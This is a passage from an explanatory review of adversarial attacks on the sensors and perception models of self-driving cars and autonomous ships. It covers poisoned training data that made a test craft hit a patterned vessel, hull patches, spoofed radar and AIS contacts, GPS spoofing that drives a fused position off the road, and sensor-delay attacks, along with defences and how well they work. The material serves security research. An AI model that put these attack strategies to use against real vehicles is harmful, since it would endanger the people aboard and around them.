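A car's software can use a map to predict where other vehicles are likely to be. But open water has few landmarks and no lanes, so another vessel may approach from almost any direction. Glare and spray can also hide a vessel, even without an attack. *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models* (Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues, 2025) lists reflections, changing light, complex backgrounds and partly hidden objects among the difficulties for detectors at sea.

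Other vessels are also small in the image. If a 4K camera covers 60 degrees, a boat 10 metres long and 2 kilometres away is only about 17 pixels wide. The software has to detect vessels at long range because a large ship takes a long time to turn or stop. Two ships approaching head-on at 12 knots each close a gap of 2 nautical miles in five minutes. Hiding a vessel for a few frames would therefore achieve little, but hiding it at long range for several minutes could leave too little time to turn.

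AIS can report a ship long before the camera detects it, but the report may be false. Reifschneider notes in *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) that a missing report also proves little, because small craft don't have to carry AIS. A radar echo with no matching report may be an ordinary fishing boat.

### RedAI and a collision at sea

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) proposed a red-teaming procedure called RedAI. The team agrees on the scope with the owner, gathers information about the system, attacks it, reports the weaknesses with possible fixes, and tests again after the owner makes changes.

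A red team assessed Bauza, a small uncrewed Royal Navy test craft operated by a university. A person ashore controls Bauza over a satellite link. If the link fails, a program takes over and runs an object detector on the forward camera. The program continues the mission if the detector finds nothing and stops the craft if it finds any object. An attacker could therefore stop the craft with a false object, or keep it moving towards a collision by hiding a real one. The red team found no defences against adversarial attacks and no second sensor to check the camera.

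In the most serious test, the researchers tampered with the detector's training images so that it learned not to report any vessel with a visible multicoloured pattern. Because a collision with Bauza would have been dangerous, they ran risky tests on Yellow Tin, a much smaller craft with the same software, and kept manual control of the throttle. Yellow Tin behaved normally until another vessel displayed the pattern, then ran into that vessel.

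This is system-level evidence from a real craft on the water, which few studies of cars or ships provide. But the attacker needed access to the training data, which an ordinary adversarial patch doesn't require, and the paper gives no success rate. The position of the sun strongly affected the result. Salt and water drops on the camera housing weakened the attack, but also worsened the detector's normal performance. *Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023), an earlier Plymouth study, also found that attacks had different effects at sea than in the laboratory.

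The other attacks on the camera were digital. In one image, small pixel changes reduced the detector's confidence in a boat from 0.82 to below 0.3, the minimum for reporting an object. Walter and colleagues considered this attack impractical, because anyone able to edit the camera's frames during a voyage could probably take control of the craft more simply. They thought an attacker was much more likely to use a patch. Their patch hid a boat that the detector had found with a confidence of 0.57 in rain and waves, but they added the patch to the image on a computer. The collision is therefore evidence about poisoned training data and doesn't show that a printed patch would have the same effect.

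### Comparing camera, radar and AIS

The lack of a second sensor led to the group's next study. Walter and colleagues used Bauza to record camera video and the radar, chart and AIS displays off Plymouth between 2022 and 2024. Their software combines the camera view and the displays into one image. Three detectors, one each for camera, radar and AIS, process this image and report objects, called contacts.

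The software then makes three checks. The first looks for the same contact in the other sources. The second compares positions, using a formula that converts a place on the radar display into a place in the camera image. The third compares details such as size: if an AIS report describes a large tanker, the radar echo should be large too. Each check raises or lowers the detector's confidence by a fixed amount:

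final confidence = initial confidence ± a₁ ± a₂ ± a₃

The result can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose each adjustment is 0.3 and a false radar contact starts with a confidence of 0.75. If it fails all three checks, its confidence falls to 0. If it passes one and fails two, its confidence is 0.45, so a detector with the usual threshold of 0.3 would still report it. The system keeps suspicious contacts and shows the new score to the operator ashore, who decides what to do.

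The researchers demonstrated attacks and defences at sea, but the figures below come from recorded scenes to which they added the attacks afterwards.

### What the loss figures mean

Loss here measures how far the system's confidence is from the truth:

loss = average of (truth − confidence)²

The true value is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one. At a confidence of 0.7, a false contact has a loss of 0.49 and a real contact has a loss of 0.09. Loss isn't the percentage of attacks that succeed, so a 35 per cent reduction in loss doesn't mean that the defence stopped 35 per cent of attacks.

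The average confidence in the table is calculated from the published average errors. Higher confidence is better in the first row because the contacts are real, but confidence should be 0 in all the other rows.

| Test | Loss, detectors alone | Loss, with checks | Average confidence, detectors alone | Average confidence, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real contacts, no attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
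| Altered radar and AIS images | 0.499 | 0.323 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Patch attack on the camera | 0.254 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One spoofed contact | 0.513 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Three spoofed contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Five spoofed contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The 35 per cent reduction is for the attack in the second row, which the study calls multi-pronged because it creates false contacts on the radar and AIS displays together. Even with the checks, the average confidence in these contacts was 0.54. JPEG compression, which tends to remove small pixel changes, worked better and reduced the loss to 0.195, but its results varied more from scene to scene, and strong compression can erase a distant boat.

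The 100 per cent reductions are for the patch and a single spoofed contact. The patch, made with white-box access to the model, caused the camera's detector to report objects that weren't there. Neither the radar nor AIS showed anything in the same place, so the checks rejected every false object. Retraining the detector on examples of such patches reduced the loss only to 0.199.

Against three spoofed contacts, the reduction was only 20 per cent. False contacts then had an average confidence of 0.69, close to the 0.75 of real contacts in the test without an attack, so an operator would have struggled to tell them apart by score. Walter and colleagues suggest that more contacts give the checks more information. That fits the improvement from three contacts to five, but not the much worse result for three than for one. A possible explanation is that, with several false radar and AIS contacts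 on the screen, some are close enough together to confirm one another.

All of these attacks added false contacts, and the study didn't measure what happens when an attack hides a real vessel. The scoring could make such an attack more harmful. If a patch hides a boat from the camera, the boat's radar echo loses one of its confirmations, which may lower the confidence assigned to it. In the shore defences that Reifschneider describes, by contrast, a radar track with no matching camera detection sets off an alarm.

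### A tanker's identity on a buoy

Before adding all three checks, the Plymouth group attacked a simpler system that only combined AIS, radar and camera data. They forged an AIS report of a ship at the position of a small floating object, such as a buoy. The radar and camera both detected the object, so all three sources seemed to agree, and the system accepted the false ship even though only the AIS report was forged.

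The size check should catch this attack, because a buoy returns a much smaller echo than a tanker, but the study reports no separate result for this case in any of its four experiments. An attacker could also claim to be a vessel about as small as the buoy. Walter and colleagues argue that matching the sizes would be harder and bring the attacker little benefit. Their argument is convincing if the attacker wants to fake a tanker, but less so if any obstacle would be enough. The program the group tested on Bauza in 2023 stopped for every object it detected, whatever its size.

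### Patches on hulls

In the most detailed study of hiding vessels, Reifschneider tested whether patches on the hulls of small uncrewed attack boats could hide them from cameras guarding a port. The cameras face across the water from the shore, so their view is similar to that from another vessel. As with road signs, the patches were optimized over many simulated views, which here included glare, spray and rough sea.

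With white-box access, the patches hid 6 of 33 boats (18 per cent) from one detector and 8 of 35 (23 per cent) from another. With grey-box access, they hid 18 to 29 per cent. They hid only 5 to 8 per cent from a detector with a different design that the attacker had no access to. The samples are too small for the difference between 18 and 29 per cent to mean much, but the drop against the unfamiliar detector is consistent with the poor transfer of sign attacks to commercial cars. All 420 attempts to make a detector label an attack boat as a harmless type of vessel failed.

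A detector may miss a boat in heavy spray even without a patch, so Reifschneider counted a miss only if the detector had found the same boat in the same simulated conditions before the patch was added. By this measure, severe glare and spray raised the patches' success rate by up to 22 percentage points.

The study used only digital patches and left out boats whose shorter side was less than 32 pixels in the image. On the smallest boats tested, a patch about a third as wide would be only 11 pixels across. With the 4K camera in the earlier example, a boat 3 metres high would have to be within about 300 metres to span 32 pixels. A ship at 12 knots covers that distance in less than a minute, so the results are weak evidence about the longer ranges at which a large ship has to act.

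Patches have worked better in images taken from above. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, reported success rates of 49 to 58 per cent with white-box access, compared with 7 to 11 per cent for patches of random noise. They found the attack less effective than similar attacks on everyday objects, because a patch is small relative to a ship and can't easily cover its key features. Such patches could affect satellite or aerial monitoring, but a navigating vessel doesn't see other ships from that angle.

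### Altered radar displays

The Plymouth test on radar and AIS images also tested adversarial examples on marine radar. In this black-box attack, the software repeatedly changed the pixels of a recorded display and kept the changes that most increased the detectors' confidence in contacts that didn't exist. The initial changes could be as large as 50 brightness levels out of 255, far more than the two or three in the earlier stop-sign example.

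Longo, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System*, studied attacks that falsify the data shown on a ship's radar display. These attacks don't depend on a weakness in a neural network, and a realistic false echo could mislead a human navigator as well as a machine. In simulations, the researchers found the attacks fairly easy to carry out and hard to detect. They also built a detector that looks for anomalies in the radar's video feed and requires no changes to the ship's equipment, and judged it effective in the same simulations.

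Both studies altered the radar picture after the radar had produced it. They therefore provide no evidence that an attacker could create the same picture by transmitting false radio echoes to a ship, as researchers have done to car radars on the road.

False contacts matter most if they change the ship's course. In *Adversarial waypoint injection attacks on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Longo, Martelli and colleagues simulated this by feeding invented vessels to collision-avoidance software in head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters. The attacker could draw the ship towards a chosen place by predicting how the software would avoid each invented vessel, even though the software was working correctly on the data it received.

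### From small craft to large ships

The Plymouth findings about detectors probably apply to larger vessels too. Both studies used versions of YOLO, a common family of object detectors, and the same model wouldn't be more resistant to attack on a larger vessel. Manasut and colleagues found that digital attacks also transferred between YOLO models trained on different public datasets of maritime images.

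The vessel's behaviour is harder to extrapolate. Bauza can stop when its detector finds something and wait for an operator. A loaded cargo ship would travel much farther before it stopped, and stopping in a busy channel could cause a collision. But a large ship's slow response also gives its software more time to compare sources. The Plymouth checks increased processing time from about 0.10 to 0.28 seconds, and a ship at 12 knots moves less than 2 metres in 0.28 seconds.

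The defence could work less well in heavy traffic, because a busy port has many more real vessels, buoys and echoes that a forged report could match by chance. The group collected its data in one test area, and the checks did much worse against three or five spoofed contacts than against one.

A large ship's sensors may also be less independent than they appear. Modern bridges connect radar, AIS and charts, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) warn in *Maritime Cybersecurity* that an attacker who compromises one component may gain access to the others. The Plymouth system had a similar weakness. Its radar and AIS detectors worked from the same combined image, so an attacker who could edit that image could falsify both at once.

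## Sensor fusion: what cross-checking stops and how it fails

Comparing sensors, as the Plymouth group's checks do, works only under certain conditions. The case for sensor fusion as a defence rests on three premises:

- Sensors fail independently, so whatever misleads one leaves the others correct.
- An attacker can reach only one sensor at a time.
- The fusion rule notices when sensors disagree and relies on the correct ones.

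Cross-checking works better when the sensors fail independently than when they fail together. Suppose an attack hides an obstacle from the camera 30 per cent of the time and from the LiDAR 20 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both sensors miss the obstacle only 6 per cent of the time. If the same feature of the obstacle causes both failures, the figure could be as high as 20 per cent.

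Disagreements between sensors can also be hard to notice. When two sensors disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. As long as one sensor is correct, some fusion rule could in principle use it to correct the result, but the vehicle has to be running that rule.

### One object that misleads camera and LiDAR

A sticker changes an object's colours but not its shape, so LiDAR still detects the object. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, altered the shape, because it affects both the camera image and the point cloud. They calculated how a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, would appear to each sensor. They then used white-box access to both detectors to adjust the model's shape until neither detector found the object.

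The researchers placed the altered objects digitally in 100 recorded street scenes, 7 metres ahead of the car, and counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object. They tested four combinations of detectors from Apollo and Autoware. The attack succeeded every time with the cone and a bench, and at least 91 per cent of the time with a child's toy car. The changes moved points on the surface by about 3.4 centimetres on average. Random dents of similar size made a cone undetectable in only 8 per cent of scenes, so ordinary damage doesn't explain the result.

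The physical evidence is less complete. The researchers drove a car with a LiDAR around a full-size printed cube, and the detector found it in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box. They then lost access to the car, so they tested camera and LiDAR together on a miniature road with a cone about 15 centimetres high. Both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, but the system found an ordinary cone at 19 of them. At full scale, these positions would be only 3 to 3.5 metres from the car.

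In a simulator, a car running the full Apollo system at 30 kilometres an hour hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100. Nobody drove a real self-driving car at one of these objects.

These systems detected objects separately with each sensor and then combined the results by fixed rules. The attack might work differently against a neural network that combines the sensor data earlier. Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs that view the object from other positions. Either could make the attack harder, although an object's shape also affects its radar echo.

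### Reaching several sensors at once

A single altered object requires no coordination between attacks, but creating a phantom with separate devices does, because the false image and the false LiDAR points must appear in the same place at almost the same moment. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) explores this with a phantom pedestrian. It assumes that an attacker projects an infrared pattern at the camera and injects points into the LiDAR, aligning the two to within 10 to 50 milliseconds.

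Researchers simulated only the intended result of an attack by pasting a pedestrian into recorded images and adding a matching cluster of LiDAR points. They concluded that coordinated false data can defeat fusion. Their simulation left out the hardest parts of carrying out the attack: cameras filter out most infrared light, lasers weaken with distance, and LiDAR injection requires precise timing. It therefore supports the claim that fusion offers little protection once both inputs contain the same false object, but it doesn't show that an attacker could achieve this on a road.

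Navigation has a similar weakness. Many self-driving cars rely on LiDAR to correct a false GPS position, but the attack by Nagata and colleagues can shift the LiDAR position too, though they didn't combine it with GPS spoofing.

### Why a confident source dominates

Even when only one source is false, it can control the combined estimate. A standard way to combine two positions is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its typical error:

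combined position = (x₁ ÷ σ₁² + x₂ ÷ σ₂²) ÷ (1 ÷ σ₁² + 1 ÷ σ₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two positions, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical errors the sources report for them. If the reported errors are accurate, this formula gives the most precise weighted average.

Suppose a car is in the centre of its lane. LiDAR correctly puts it at 0 metres, but a spoofed GPS receiver puts it 1 metre to the right. The last column of the table shows this 1-metre gap divided by the gap that the reported errors would typically produce, √(σ₁² + σ₂²). A common test rejects a reading if the result is above about 2.

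| Situation | LiDAR's reported error (m) | GPS's reported error (m) | Combined position (m) | Gap ÷ typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR more precise than GPS | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| False GPS reports high precision | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 8.9 |
| LiDAR temporarily uncertain | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 1.5 |

In the second row, GPS has a weight of 400 and LiDAR a weight of 100, so the estimate moves 80 centimetres towards the false position. Yet its reported error is only 4.5 centimetres, because the formula does not account for how far apart the GPS and LiDAR positions are.

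A separate test of the gap would catch this, since sources that precise should almost never differ by a metre. The case in the third row is more dangerous because GPS reports its ordinary precision while LiDAR is less certain than usual. GPS gains the same influence, but the gap looks like normal noise. An attacker who waits for such a moment doesn't need to fake high precision.

### How GPS spoofing took over a fused position

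*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) presents FusionRipper, an attack that exploits these moments. Its main target was Apollo's positioning software, which uses a Kalman filter to combine GPS and inertial sensor data with a LiDAR position based on a detailed map. The software's normal error was about 5 centimetres.

The researchers first measured how much protection fusion gave. For each ten-second period in a recorded drive, they searched for the false GPS positions that would shift the car's estimated position furthest sideways. In 76 per cent of the periods, even the best attack shifted it by less than 0.895 metres, the distance they calculated would take a car off a local road. In artificial data without sensor noise, the largest shift was under 8 centimetres. LiDAR supplied five positions for every GPS position and quickly corrected the error.

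However, in 14 per cent of the periods in the real recording, the shift exceeded 2 metres. This mostly happened when the LiDAR position and the filter's own estimate were unusually uncertain, so the filter gave GPS more weight and moved towards the false position. Because the filter tests each new reading against its running estimate, the correct LiDAR positions then began to look like outliers. Once the filter rejected them, nothing corrected the GPS error, and it grew exponentially.

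An attacker can't see the filter's uncertainty but can infer it from how the car moves. In FusionRipper, a following vehicle sends false GPS signals with a small, constant sideways offset and watches the victim's position in its lane. If the car starts to drift noticeably, the filter is probably relying on GPS, and the attacker rapidly increases the offset. The car moves in the opposite direction to the offset because its controller tries to correct the apparent drift, steering left if the car seems too far right.

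The researchers tested the attack on six recorded drives, starting from every possible moment and allowing two minutes each time. With the best settings for each drive, at least 97 per cent of attempts would have taken the car off the road, and at least 91.3 per cent would have put it in the oncoming lane. On Apollo's own recording, the full attack would have taken the car off the road in 98 per cent of attempts, compared with 14.1 per cent for the constant offset alone and 10.1 per cent for the rapid increase alone.

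The headline rates favour the attacker because the researchers chose the settings after trying many on the same recordings. When they chose the settings using other drives, the average rates fell to 84.2 and 80.7 per cent. The five drives that didn't come from Apollo lacked the necessary LiDAR map, so the researchers substituted perfect LiDAR positions, which should have made the attack harder.

The researchers then ran the whole Apollo system in a simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in the other. They didn't attack a real self-driving car. The results assume that the attacker can capture the GPS receiver without raising an alarm and track the moving car to within centimetres. Apollo's was the only production-grade positioning software they could test, so they couldn't say whether Waymo or other companies were vulnerable. They contacted 29 companies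 before publication. By January 2021, 17 were investigating and one was working on a fix (Synced, 2021).

The car's motion can also make it easier to spoof. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ghost Navigator*, found that their fusion filter relied more on GPS when the car accelerated, and that false signals caused larger shifts at higher speeds. An attacker could therefore time the attack by watching the car accelerate, without first testing the filter with a small offset. In their comparison, this attack took the car off the road in 82 per cent of attempts, against 59.5 per cent for FusionRipper.

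FusionRipper's much lower rate in this comparison shows how strongly the results depend on the test conditions. The new attack also started only in selected phases of the drive, while FusionRipper started at random points. *Ghost Navigator* checked the effect of speed on Apollo using real drives at no more than 4.5 metres a second (about 16 kilometres an hour), and both attacks used simulated GPS signals.

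### Checking the position against lane markings

The FusionRipper study suggested checking the fused position against lane markings seen by a camera. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) built such a defence, called LD³, in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*. It works because the attack makes the two measurements disagree. If the fused position is falsely 0.5 metres right of centre, the car steers until it is really 0.5 metres left of centre. The camera then shows the car on the left while the fused position puts it on the right, a difference of 1 metre. In the researchers' recordings of normal driving, the difference stayed below 0.6 metres.

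On four recorded drives, LD³ detected every FusionRipper attack before the car would have crossed the lane line, with no false alarms. It also correctly classified all 98 attacked and 98 normal road segments in a night-time recording to which the researchers had added the effect of an earlier attack.

Detecting the attack wasn't enough to keep the car in its lane. When the car braked but continued to steer by the fused position, over 75 per cent of attacks on one highway recording still reached their goal. While braking, LD³ therefore steers by a combination of the fused position and the camera's measurement, giving less weight to whichever is pushing the car further sideways. In a few highway cases the car briefly crossed the lane line, but it always stopped inside its lane.

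The researchers also tested LD³ on a car-sized vehicle in a car park, at 2 and 4 metres a second. With the defence, the vehicle stopped within about 10 centimetres of the lane centre. Without it, the vehicle drifted more than 2 metres, and they had to stop it by remote control. This tested the steering response more than the camera, because they supplied the true lane position from a map. They added the false position directly to the software's output instead of transmitting false GPS signals.

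An adaptive attacker could try to keep the difference just below the alarm threshold. The researchers calculated that this could move the car 0.7 metres, about as far as the lane line. If the attacker could also predict the camera's measurement errors, the shift could reach 0.99 metres with an average error and 1.29 metres with a rare, large one. The researchers considered the defence successful because the attack's goal on a local road was 1.3 metres. But the 0.99-metre and 1.29-metre shifts both exceed 0.895 metres, the distance needed to leave a local road according to the 2020 study. Such an attack would be much harder than FusionRipper because it would require detailed knowledge of the camera's errors and instant control over the fused position.

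Missing lane markings are a fairly small problem because an attacker using FusionRipper can't choose when the filter will become vulnerable. Only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts reached their goal where there were no markings. An attacker who targets both GPS and the lane camera is a greater concern, but the study excluded this case. Even a correct alarm can cause harm, since stopping in a highway lane is dangerous and the attacker may only want to stop the car.

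### Real sensor data from the wrong moment

Fusion also depends on comparing measurements from the same moment. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) presents DejaVu, an attack that delays data from one sensor without changing its contents. If a LiDAR scans ten times a second, a delay of one scan is a tenth of a second. A car crossing the road at 15 metres a second moves 1.5 metres in that time, so its delayed LiDAR points no longer match its position in the camera image.

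The fusion networks didn't reliably favour the newer data when the LiDAR and camera data conflicted. In one example, the network reported a pedestrian who appeared in an old LiDAR scan but was no longer in the current camera view, an error that can cause phantom braking. An old scan can also lack a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road, and the vehicle can hit them if the network misses them as a result.

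Delaying LiDAR by one frame reduced a standard score for car detection by up to 88.5 per cent. Object tracking depended more on the camera, and a three-frame camera delay reduced tracking accuracy for cars by 73 per cent. Such scores also penalise detections in the wrong place, so these percentages aren't the share of cars that the networks missed. The results show that the networks relied heavily on one sensor for each task, so the other sensor provided little backup.

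DejaVu requires access to the vehicle's internal network, which makes it much harder to mount than a roadside attack. The attacker might disrupt the clocks that synchronize the sensors, put false timestamps on old data, or impersonate a sensor in the driving software. The researchers showed that false timestamps could cause misalignment on a test network of automotive hardware. In a separate simulation with Autoware, replayed data led to collisions and phantom braking. They didn't test the attack on a moving car.

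Shahriar and colleagues argue that several existing consistency checks would miss the attack. The objects in the delayed data have realistic shapes, follow plausible paths and appear in ordinary combinations, because the sensor recorded them. A check that compares camera and LiDAR data may also allow for small timing differences, and the attacker can keep the delay within that allowance. A defence would need to verify when each measurement was made as well as what it contains.

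### How much of this researchers have tested

Khan and colleagues' review covers 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on vehicle perception, published from 2019 to 2025. Only seven test attacks on fusion systems, and some of those falsify the input to just one sensor. The seven include FusionRipper and the altered-object attack by Cao and colleagues, so much of the evidence on fusion attacks comes from a few experiments on the same open-source software.

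Only 15 of the 48 studies include real-world tests, and even fewer cover varied weather and lighting. Sixteen propose defences that use several sensors, but Khan and colleagues found that researchers often recommend fusion without testing whether it would stop the attack they demonstrated. The evidence for LD³ is stronger because its developers tested both the alarm and the response, then looked for ways around them.

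The review attributes the gap partly to cost and access. Testing an attack on fusion can require equipment for several sensors, a closed track and expertise in different fields, and companies rarely disclose how their vehicles combine sensor data. Common driving simulators also don't model effects such as a laser saturating a camera. The published experiments therefore don't show whether commercial fusion systems are more or less resistant than Apollo's.

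## Adversarial training and input cleaning

Comparing sensors helps only if at least one of them gives a correct result, so researchers also try to make each perception model harder to mislead. In adversarial training, they train the model on attacked data. Input cleaning tries to remove the attack from the image or scan before the model processes it, without changing the model itself.

### Training for the worst case

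Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within a set limit:

choose weights θ to minimize the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is the correct answer and δ is a change to the image. This is a min-max problem because the attacker maximizes the loss and the developer minimizes that maximum.

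Suppose one set of weights gives an average loss of 0.1 on clean images and 3.0 under the worst allowed changes, while another gives 0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary training would select the first set and adversarial training the second, which resists attacks better but does slightly worse on clean images. Mądry and colleagues found this trade-off in 2017 with a classifier of small photographs. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under attack from 3.5 to 45.8 per cent but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent.

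Nobody can compute the worst change exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. In each training step, the software runs the network forwards on a batch of images to get the loss, then backwards to get the gradient for each pixel. It adjusts the pixels and repeats this, perhaps ten times. It then runs the network forwards and backwards on the attacked images to update the weights. An ordinary training step includes only that last part, so a step with ten rounds of attack takes about 11 times as much computation. The software can't reuse old attacks indefinitely, because every update to the weights changes which pixels matter most. The finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one.

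Adversarial training takes less computation when one backward pass supplies the gradients for both the pixels and the weights. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used this method to train object detectors. Their software updates the attack and the weights together, processes each batch eight times in a row, and makes an eighth as many passes through the dataset. Training took 38 to 48 hours on eight graphics processors, depending on the detector. They describe the computation required as comparable to that of standard training.

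### Detectors trained on patches

During training, Li and colleagues attacked each image in two ways. They added patches to about half of the objects, changing pixels by up to 64 brightness levels out of 255, and altered the whole image by up to 4 levels. They trained the detectors on everyday photographs and then tested how well the detectors found people.

The table gives results for one detector, Faster R-CNN. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. The patch test used real photographs, while the clothing tests used computer-generated people in patterned outfits. The attacker had white-box access and designed each attack against the defended detector. SAC and Jedi are cleaning methods that try to find and remove a patch.

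| Defence | Clean photographs | Patch | Clean generated scenes | Repeating-pattern clothing | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Training on small changes only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT gave the best protection against all three attacks, although its training included no patterned clothing. A detector trained on patches alone scored 35.4 against the patch attack, no better than the undefended detector. Adding the small change across the whole image raised the score to 72.8, and concentrating the patch on the areas where the detector was most sensitive raised it to 77.6. Training on ever larger patches didn't help, probably because a large patch destroys too much of the object for the detector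 to learn from.

The physical evidence consists of four videos of people wearing adversarial clothing. The adversarially trained detector found the people in most frames and the ordinary detector often missed them, but Li and colleagues give no detection rates. None of these tests involved a vehicle.

### LiDAR and driving models

Some LiDAR training described as adversarial has been tested only against ordinary noise. In *INTACT*, Darabi, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on scans with important points removed or displaced, and gradually made the disturbances harder. One detector's score for cars fell from 77.3 to 56.1 when the researchers removed half of the points, but their full method restored it to 75.8. Under random noise, the adversarial part of the training raised the score from 50.9 to 67.2. Rain or a faulty sensor might cause similar disturbances, but an attacker would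 choose the most harmful points to move, so the improvement could be much smaller under attack.

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used adversarial attacks and found current detectors fragile, even for objects close to the car. Detectors trained on Waymo's dense scans were also highly sensitive, so more detailed data didn't solve the problem. The study recommends adding adversarial examples to the training data.

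A small amount of adversarial training may achieve little. *SABER* (2025) describes a test on BEVDet, a driving model that locates objects in a top-down view of the car's surroundings. The researchers replaced 10 per cent of the training data with images altered by projected gradient descent and trained the model for two more passes through the data. A 3D adversarial object designed against the original model still substantially reduced the retrained model's accuracy. The object was very different from the altered images, so longer training on similar objects might still help.

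### Where the protection stops

Adversarial training protects best against attacks that resemble the training examples. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small YOLO detector on stop signs with adversarial patches, then tested it on patches attached to other objects. The table shows how often a patch made the detector miss, mislabel or badly misplace the object. The researchers added the patches digitally and designed them against the undefended detector, so an adaptive attack might succeed more often.

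| Object with the patch | Attack success, no defence (%) | Attack success, trained on stop signs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 72.8 | 19.0 |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5 | 67.6 |
| Person, square patch | 58.7 | 64.6 |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9 | 48.3 |
| Car, patch in a fixed place | 91.3 | 61.4 |

The training cut the attacks' success rate on stop signs by almost three-quarters but gave no useful protection for people. The reductions for cars and traffic lights fell in between. A carmaker would therefore have to train on every kind of object that matters, and on more than one style of attack. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on a particular attack goal, size limit and loss function, so the protection may not carry over to new attacks or models.

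The size limit is a particular problem on the road, where a sticker can turn white pixels black. There is no reason to expect a model trained on changes of up to 4 brightness levels to resist such a sticker. This training sometimes helps anyway, as it did for Faster R-CNN in the earlier table, but it lowered another detector's score under a patch attack, that of FCOS, from 53.9 to 29.9. Li and colleagues' combined training raised the FCOS score only to 58.0.

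A limit on pixel changes doesn't describe generated scenes or signs with written commands. Even Zeng and colleagues, whose altered camera frames stay close to the originals, limited the changes in their generator's compressed representation, not in the pixels. They tested no defences, so it is unknown how well a retrained driving model would resist their attack.

Altered shapes have also proved difficult to defend against. Cao and colleagues designed objects to mislead camera and LiDAR together. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) reports that a set of defences including image compression, smoothing and adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate only to 66 per cent.

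In recent work, adversarial training often reduces accuracy on clean images only modestly. Wu and colleagues' detector scored 56.2 on ordinary images before adversarial training and 53.9 after it. In Li and colleagues' tests, the score fell by less than a point on real photographs and rose on generated scenes. The larger problem is how much accuracy still drops under attack. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that RobustDet, a detector with a special architecture for handling attacked images, did better than two earlier forms of adversarial training but still scored at least 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones.

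Li and colleagues left YOLO detectors out of their study because no suitable backbone, the part of a detector that extracts features from the image, was available for them. They argue that adversarial training works for a detector only if its backbone has already been adversarially trained on a large image collection. Wu and colleagues' stop-sign result suggests that narrower protection is possible without such a backbone. This matters for vessels too, since the Plymouth group's detectors were versions of YOLO.

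### Compression and patch removal

JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail, so it can remove a faint adversarial change, which is mostly fine detail. For example, if software rounds brightness values to the nearest multiple of 16, 98 and 100 both become 96, and an attacker's change from 98 to 100 disappears. JPEG rounds the strengths of patterns within small blocks instead of single pixels, but the effect is similar.

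A printed patch must be visible at a distance, so its features are too bold for compression to remove. Across Wu and colleagues' ten tests with patches, JPEG compression never lowered the attack's success rate by more than 4.3 percentage points, and in three tests it raised the rate. Compression also reduced the score on ordinary images from 56.2 to 53.7 and made processing take 6.7 times as long. It worked much better against the altered radar and AIS displays in the Plymouth study, where the attack consisted of many pixel changes. Walter and colleagues observe that such defences often work against only one type of attack.

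Other methods detect the patch and erase it. SAC uses a second network to mark suspicious areas, then completes the marked shape and covers it. In Wu and colleagues' tests, SAC cut the success rate of square patches on people from 58.7 to 12.4 per cent. Rectangular patches on people still succeeded 63.5 per cent of the time, and SAC had no effect on any of the four attacks on stop signs. Methods that recognise patches by their appearance can miss patches that look different from those they were designed to detect.

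### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model can clean an image without first finding the attack. DiffPure, a method from 2022, adds random noise to the image, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise and reconstruct a plausible image. In the earlier diffusion example, the noisy image is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise. An adversarial change of 0.03 therefore shrinks to 0.024 and is masked by noise that is typically about 25 times as large.

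The noise must be strong enough to disrupt the attack, but too much also hides real details, such as a distant pedestrian, which the model may fail to restore. A bold patch survives more noise than a faint change because its pixels differ strongly from the original image and form a large pattern.

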